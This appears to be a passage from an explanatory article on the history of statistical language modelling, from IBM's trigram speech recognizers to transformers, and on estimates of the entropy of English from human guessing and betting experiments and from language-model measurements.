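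A rival program, paid for by the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, relied mainly on hand-written rules. Jelinek's group took over Shannon's picture of a noisy channel. A speaker has a string of words W in mind, and speaking and recording turn it into a sound signal A. The recognizer has to work back from A to the most probable W. By the rules of probability, this is the W that gives the largest value of

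P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the chance of this sound if someone says these words. The second, the language model, is the chance that someone says these words. In many American accents, "writer" and "rider" sound nearly the same, so the sound barely distinguishes "Joe is a writer of novels" from "Joe is a rider of novels". In Church and Mercer's example, listeners hear "writer" because they know what people are likely to say, and a language model roughly substitutes for that knowledge.

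Jelinek credits IBM with coining the terms "acoustic model", "language model" and "perplexity". The ARPA groups measured the difficulty of a task by its branching factor, the average number of ways a sentence could continue. Jelinek called this a false measure. It gives rare and common continuations equal weight, while perplexity, which he defined as 2 to the power of the entropy, weights them by probability. IBM's first test used an artificial grammar that produced sentences such as "Some matters survive never between those systems". The grammar's perplexity was about 7, compared with 2 for ARPA's.

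The group had inherited a recognizer in which experts had set all the bonuses and penalties by hand. According to Church and Mercer, it got 35% of test sentences right, and 82 to 83% once the group used probabilities estimated from recordings instead. The group then replaced the pronunciation dictionary with spelling, so that "through" became something like "tuh huh ruh oh uu guh huh", and the trained system still got 43% right. The gap between training and hand-tuning is too large to be explained by Mercer's membership in the group or by the small grammar, which fitted on a single sheet of paper.

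Around 1978, the group moved on to real sentences from IBM's office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Nobody knew the probabilities of these sentences. The linguist Stan Petrick had told the group, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never did. Their colleague John Cocke suggested word trigrams, which give the chance of each word after the two before it, and the group used them. Shannon had found this step too laborious in 1948.

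The obvious way to estimate the probability of a word given the two before it is to count how often all three occur together and divide by the count for the first two. But people constantly say combinations that are missing from the training text. One missing trigram gives the whole sentence a probability of zero, and the speech recognizer will then get it wrong however clear the sound is. More text doesn't solve this problem. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) reports that Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna" on the internet.

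IBM's first remedy was to mix three estimates, a method known as linear interpolation:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Each f is a frequency from the training text, and the weights λ add up to one. Say the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trigram has never occurred. If the word follows the previous word 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all text, its probability is 0 + 0.006 + 0.0001, or about 0.6%. The weights have to be chosen using text that was not used for the counts, because on the original text the trigram frequencies always fit best and would get all the weight.

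Church and Mercer reprint a 1985 example from Jelinek that is much like Shannon's reduced text, but with words instead of letters. For "We need to resolve all of the important issues", the trigram model ranked the correct words 9th, 7th, 1st, 85th, 9th, 2nd, 1st, 657th and 14th. It did best on short words such as "to" and "the". These are also the hardest to hear, so the language model helped most with the words the acoustic model handled worst.

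Jelinek's group was "sure" that grammar would eventually do better and commissioned a large collection of hand-parsed sentences. In 1993, Church and Mercer reported that parsers still predicted a speaker's next words worse than n-grams did.

### From tables to networks

A trigram table has a separate entry for every combination, so counts for "blue car" don't help predict "green car". In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, or parameters. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the network turned each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and used the vectors of the last few words to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Training also adjusted the vectors, and words with similar uses ended up with similar vectors, so evidence about one word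 carried over to others like it. Pereira's 16 classes had done this on a small scale. The last step of such a network also gives every word in the vocabulary a probability above zero, which removes the problem of zero counts.

The idea attracted little interest for several years. It spread after about 2012, when researchers found that training on simple word-prediction tasks with large amounts of text produced vectors useful for many other purposes.

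Bengio's network could use only a fixed number of preceding words. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, can use thousands, and Millière writes that virtually all modern language models are transformers. Its input is a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words, each with its own vector. In every layer, a step called attention updates each vector with information from earlier ones, using weights it calculates from the vectors themselves, while a mask hides later tokens. The model can therefore use a sentence's subject directly when predicting its verb, however many words separate them, provided that both fit into the input. The final layer gives probabilities for the next token at every position, so a passage of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand predictions to score at once.

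### The training loss

The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it:

P(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Training looks for the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of tokens gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

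Loss = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the text has a probability of 1/64. The scores are 1, 3 and 2 bits, so the loss is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4. Most programs use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit of the loss. Over enough fresh text from the same source, the average loss approaches the cross-entropy, which can't be lower than the entropy of the source. Since that entropy doesn't depend on the model, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence by the same amount.

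A computer works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of text, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Williamson trained a small transformer on Shakespeare and asked it to continue "To be or not". After 200 steps, it produced jumbled letters. After 1,000, it wrote "To be or nothing are good men", and by 2,400 it produced a passable imitation of Shakespeare. The progression resembles Shannon's series of samples, though Shannon had to build a new process for each stage.

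### Pretraining and post-training in 2026

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text, still uses this loss. Williamson's lecture notes from July 2026 and Xiao and Zhu's textbook from October both describe pretraining this way. The model BERT used a variant. It learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, much as Shannon's subject restored deleted letters in 1948, and its loss was the cross-entropy on the hidden words. But models that generate text normally learn to predict the next token.

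A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, likely to produce insults, lies or gibberish as often as its sources do. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) divides this into two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to examples of instructions with good responses. The second, reinforcement learning, drops that loss. Instead, the model writes whole responses, a reward function rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The reward often comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. Williamson notes that the leading laboratories keep many details of post-training secret,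 which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much each step contributes.

Rewards also change what a model's probabilities mean. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained on a faithful record of the tosses minimizes cross-entropy by giving heads a probability of 70%. A model rewarded for correct calls should say heads every time, because it will then be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it says heads in only 70% of its calls. The probability it gives to the word "heads" will therefore move toward 100%. For this reason, Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state the odds in its answer instead of reading them off its token probabilities. Shannon's simplest game, with one guess per letter, rewarded people in the same way, because the best strategy was to name the most likely letter every time, whether its chance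 was 30% or 99%.

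## How predictable is English by later measurements, and do models predict it better than people?

Shannon's guessing game put the entropy of English in a wide range, from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on each letter, which recorded how sure they were as well as what they guessed.

### Betting on the next letter

Before each letter, the subject divided their capital among Shannon's 27 symbols. The odds were 27-for-1, so the subject got back 27 times the amount bet on the correct symbol and lost the rest. Betting equally on all 27 symbols leaves the capital unchanged, while betting half of it on the correct symbol multiplies it by 13.5.

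If b is the share of capital on each correct symbol, a starting capital of 1 becomes S = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ after n letters. The conversion to bits, which Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, sets out for students, is

bits per letter = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

This is the cross-entropy of the text, using the shares of capital the subject bets on each letter as the model's probabilities. If the capital never grows, the estimate is 4.75 bits per letter, the maximum. At 1.34 bits per letter, one dollar would grow to about 10⁷⁷ dollars over 75 letters.

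Twelve subjects bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, the biography that Shannon had used. According to Teahan and Cleary, their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter, and a weighted combination of their bets gave 1.25. Another published figure, 1.34, comes from the average of the twelve final fortunes, and it depends almost entirely on the best subject. If the other eleven had gone broke, the average would be a twelfth of the best subject's fortune. Dividing by 12 raises the estimate by only (log₂ 12)/75, or 0.05 bits per letter, from 1.29 to 1.34.

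The passage was only 75 letters long, and it may have been harder to predict than most of the book. Teahan and Cleary's compression program, trained on related books, needed 1.73 bits per character for the passage but 1.49 for the whole last chapter. In a second experiment, two subjects bet on 220 letters of a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*.

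### Shannon's game with hundreds of players

Ren and colleagues tried betting too, but most of their subjects gave up before finishing, so the researchers went back to Shannon's game. They recruited 683 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 172,954 letter predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The success rate of first guesses kept rising as people saw more of the preceding letters, reaching nearly 80% with about 100. This supports Shannon against Moradi and colleagues, who had found no gain beyond 32 letters.

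The upper bound was lowest, at 1.41 bits, when about 70 letters were known. Ren and colleagues then fitted a curve to estimate the value for unlimited context, and got 1.22 bits from the 1,000 best sessions. They repeated the calculation on random sets of 100 sessions to see how a sample as small as Shannon's would affect the estimate. Nine in ten results fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. Their average was 0.07 bits lower than the estimate from 1,000 sessions, because small samples miss rare, surprising letters. Shannon's upper bound may therefore have been slightly too low.

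Using only the best sessions makes sense in principle, since entropy depends on the best possible prediction and a bored worker's guesses inflate the estimate. But a session can also look good because the player was lucky, had an easy sentence or looked up the answer. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) gave 184 volunteers the first 70 characters of sentences from recent Ukrainian news and had them guess the rest. After removing 30 suspiciously good sessions and then the worst 65% of the remainder, they got an upper bound of 1.20 bits per character. Keeping the poor sessions would have given 1.83, and removing the worst 80% would have given 0.90. Because the bound depends so much on the cutoff, its closeness to the English figure of 1.22 is weak evidence that the two languages are equally predictable.

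### A benchmark from IBM

A computer model can score millions of characters, too many for a person to guess without getting bored. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used a word trigram model from IBM, trained on 583 million words of news, office mail, court depositions and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, which is named after Brown University and contains samples from 500 documents printed in 1961, 5.96 million characters in total. The cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character.

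The model predicted characters by combining a model of words with separate models for spelling, capital letters and spacing. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 of the 1.75 bits per character. Spelling accounted for 0.08 bits, all for words missing from the 293,181-entry vocabulary, such as "Khrushchev", which occurs 68 times in the corpus.

The result is well above Shannon's 1.3 bits, probably because people predict better than a model that uses only the last two words. Brown and colleagues called the trigram idea "almost moronic" as linguistics. Their model also had to predict 95 different characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation. When Teahan and Cleary reduced ordinary text to 27 symbols, it compressed about 10% better. The higher figure is still more reliable as an upper bound, since it comes from millions of characters instead of a few hundred.

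Brown and colleagues offered the test as a challenge to other researchers and hoped for steadily lower bounds. Each better model would also tighten the estimate for the text. Because the test scored models by character, researchers didn't have to agree on a vocabulary, and the calculation was within a modest research budget. Even restricting a model to words that occur in the corpus would make the bound invalid, because that uses knowledge of the test text to lower the score.

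### Beyond 100 characters

Many readers took Shannon's figure of about one bit as a lower limit, although he had suggested that longer-range structure might reduce it. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a curve in which F_N, the uncertainty about the next letter, falls in proportion to 1/√N. Four times as much context would then halve the uncertainty. If this continued forever, the entropy per character would tend to zero. A longer text would still contain more information, but a book four times as long would contain only twice as much.

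Most researchers suppose that the limit is above zero, according to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023). A weaker form of Hilberg's conjecture doesn't specify the limit and holds only that the information shared by two neighboring blocks of text grows as a power of their length. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) links this growth to the idea that texts repeatedly refer to a large store of facts. For example, once you learn who the butler is in a novel, hundreds of later sentences become a little easier to predict.

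People can't play Shannon's game with thousands of letters of context for long enough to test this, but language models can. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three published by large laboratories and one they trained themselves. They took 30,000 long passages from a collection of web pages. At each position, they recorded the code length of the next token under the model and converted it to bits per character. The average gave an upper bound on the entropy with that much context.

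With 100 characters of context, all four models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. The code length kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, with no sign of leveling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models agreed almost perfectly. They disagreed more below 100 characters, even though you might expect spelling and grammar to make prediction easy there.

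Part of the decline came from tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty, which became more common as the context grew. The rest came from generally better predictions of the other tokens. Scheibner and colleagues also found long-range structure without using a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. In the web text, characters thousands of places apart still shared a very small but measurable amount of information.

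The decline was much slower than under Hilberg's formula, which would cut the entropy to a tenth going from 100 to 10,000 characters. The results are compatible with any limit below the last measured point, including zero. The upper bound could also be falling partly because the model needs a lot of text to identify the kind of document.

Poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, had much longer codes than web pages or Wikipedia, and their curve seemed to reach a real plateau. But the poetry passages were only half as long as the others, and there were far fewer of them. Scheibner and colleagues also could not tell whether differences between genres come from the texts or from how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

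### Comparing the figures

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why the entropy of English is near one bit per character. They first measured it with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 925 stories from the online forum Reddit, and got 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token. They assumed three to four characters per token, which gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. But one of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used averaged 4.79 characters per token on web text, and at that rate 3.69 bits per token would be 0.77 bits per character.

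Zhong and colleagues then had a language model divide each story into at most four meaningful parts and keep dividing those parts down to single words. The sizes of the parts resembled those produced by cutting a text at random places. With up to four parts at each step, the calculated entropy of such random cutting is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the Llama figure. Children's stories fitted best with two or three parts and had lower entropy, while modern poems fitted best with six and had higher entropy.

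The agreement across four kinds of text is striking, but it may not explain much, because two stories can be divided into parts in the same way and have nothing else in common. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and that language models produced both the divisions and the entropy figures.

The main estimates since Shannon's differ in almost every respect:

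| Study | Predictor | Text | Alphabet | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover and King | 12 people betting, combined | 75 letters of a biography | 27 symbols | 1.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | Word trigram model | 500 documents from 1961 | 95 symbols | 1.75 |
| Ren and colleagues | People, best sessions | Business news | 27 symbols | 1.22 |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues | People, best sessions | Ukrainian news | 34 symbols | 1.20 |
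| Scheibner and colleagues | Four language models | Web pages, 100 characters of context | 93 symbols | Between 0.6 and 1.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Reddit stories | Tokens | About 0.9 to 1.2 |

Cover and King pointed out that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy, so the table doesn't show steady progress toward one number. The four models fall within Shannon's bounds, but they were measured on web pages using 93 symbols, whereas his bounds come from a biography using 27.

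### The constant in scaling laws

Another estimate of the floor comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Williamson gives the usual form:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the losses of trained models. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches L∞. A model with unlimited parameters and training text should match the true probabilities, so researchers interpret L∞ as the entropy of the text.

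But very different constants can fit the same measurements. Take two made-up curves, 0.5 + 0.5/x^0.2 and 1/x^0.078, where x is the size of a model relative to the smallest one tested. As x goes from 1 to 100, both fall from 1 bit to 0.70 bits, and they differ by at most about 0.02 bits. Yet the first levels off at 0.5 bits, while the second continues toward zero. When Ren and colleagues fitted three formulas to the same data from human guesses, they got limits of 1.35, 1.39 and 1.57 bits, the last of which was higher than values they had already observed. They could not rule out a limit of zero either.

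The success of scaling laws doesn't settle the question, because *Multiperiodic Processes* reports a proof that Hilberg's law itself implies a scaling law. Even an exact L∞ would describe only one collection of text, divided into one set of tokens and read with a limited context, and it would change with the mix of web pages and poems.

### People against models

For years, people assumed that humans predicted text better than language models. One widely quoted comparison put human perplexity at 12 per word and that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 20.5. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study in which people had only rated how human some sentences looked, and researchers had then extrapolated a curve far beyond their data.

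Shlegeris and colleagues had sixty people read web text one token at a time and guess the next token. Their 18,530 guesses were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters, small by later standards, beat every participant. Seven people who practiced for about five hours did no better than the rest.

Predicting tokens puts people at a disadvantage because few readers know where a model's vocabulary splits a word. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, though this filter may also have removed rare names that models predict better than people do.

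A second experiment tried to measure people's perplexity. Nobody can assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two continuations at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model, GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. With enough comparisons, you can estimate the probability that people give to the correct token. People again did worse than small models. But some participants found the scoring confusing, and perplexity heavily penalizes overconfidence, so the experiment tested skill at estimating probabilities as well as knowledge of English.

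The newer Ukrainian study compared people and models on letters instead of tokens. Lavreniuk and colleagues gave nine models the sentences their volunteers had seen. Google's Gemma 3 needed 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion, and all nine models scored below the volunteers' upper bound of 1.20. The conditions were unequal, because the models worked with capitals and punctuation, which the volunteers never saw. Scoring by counted guesses also put the volunteers at a disadvantage.

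Lavreniuk and colleagues suspect that the models are overfitted to news, because several scored close to the volunteers' lower bound of 0.60. This is a weak reason, since the lower bound holds only for ideal predictors. The formula printed in their paper, Σ qᵢ log₂ i, also gives smaller values than Shannon's: 0.65 bits instead of 1.10 for the example in Shannon's diagram. The articles also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

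Models now predict ordinary text better than people do. All of these contests have flaws, but their results agree, and the gap in the token game is too wide for the flaws to explain easily.

### Prediction and understanding

Some researchers think a model can predict well without understanding anything. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, a lower loss shows only that a model has learned more about how people combine words.

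Williamson disputes this with two examples. The first is the opening of a children's book on algebra, about a monkey called Genius. The reader has few clues to the next word, so guessing it really is a game of statistics. The second is a proof from a graduate textbook on geometry, cut off just before the name of a point. A reader who doesn't know the subject can tell that a point should come next, but only one who follows the proof can be nearly certain which point it is. Since predicting a text can require any amount of reasoning, Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting tokens "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

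The example shows that predicting the next token is not inherently shallow. It is harder to draw conclusions from it about a particular model with a low average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following an argument, and a model that can't follow it assigns equal probability to four candidates. The model loses 2 bits on that token, which adds only 0.002 bits per token to its average loss. Better predictions of names or punctuation could easily offset that.

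The 1992 trigram model used only two words of context, yet it reduced the uncertainty from a maximum of 6.57 bits per character to 1.75, or by nearly three-quarters. Most of what makes English predictable therefore requires no understanding in Williamson's sense. The contests with people are also a reason for caution, since Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherently than GPT-2 even though they predict worse. This is possible because a writer needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to weigh all the plausible ones, as a predictor does.

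A better test of Williamson's claim would check whether a model can predict tokens like the missing point in proofs it has never seen. If it kept getting them right, this would be hard to explain by word patterns alone. Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world outside the text could still deny that the model understands, and no prediction score could settle that disagreement.
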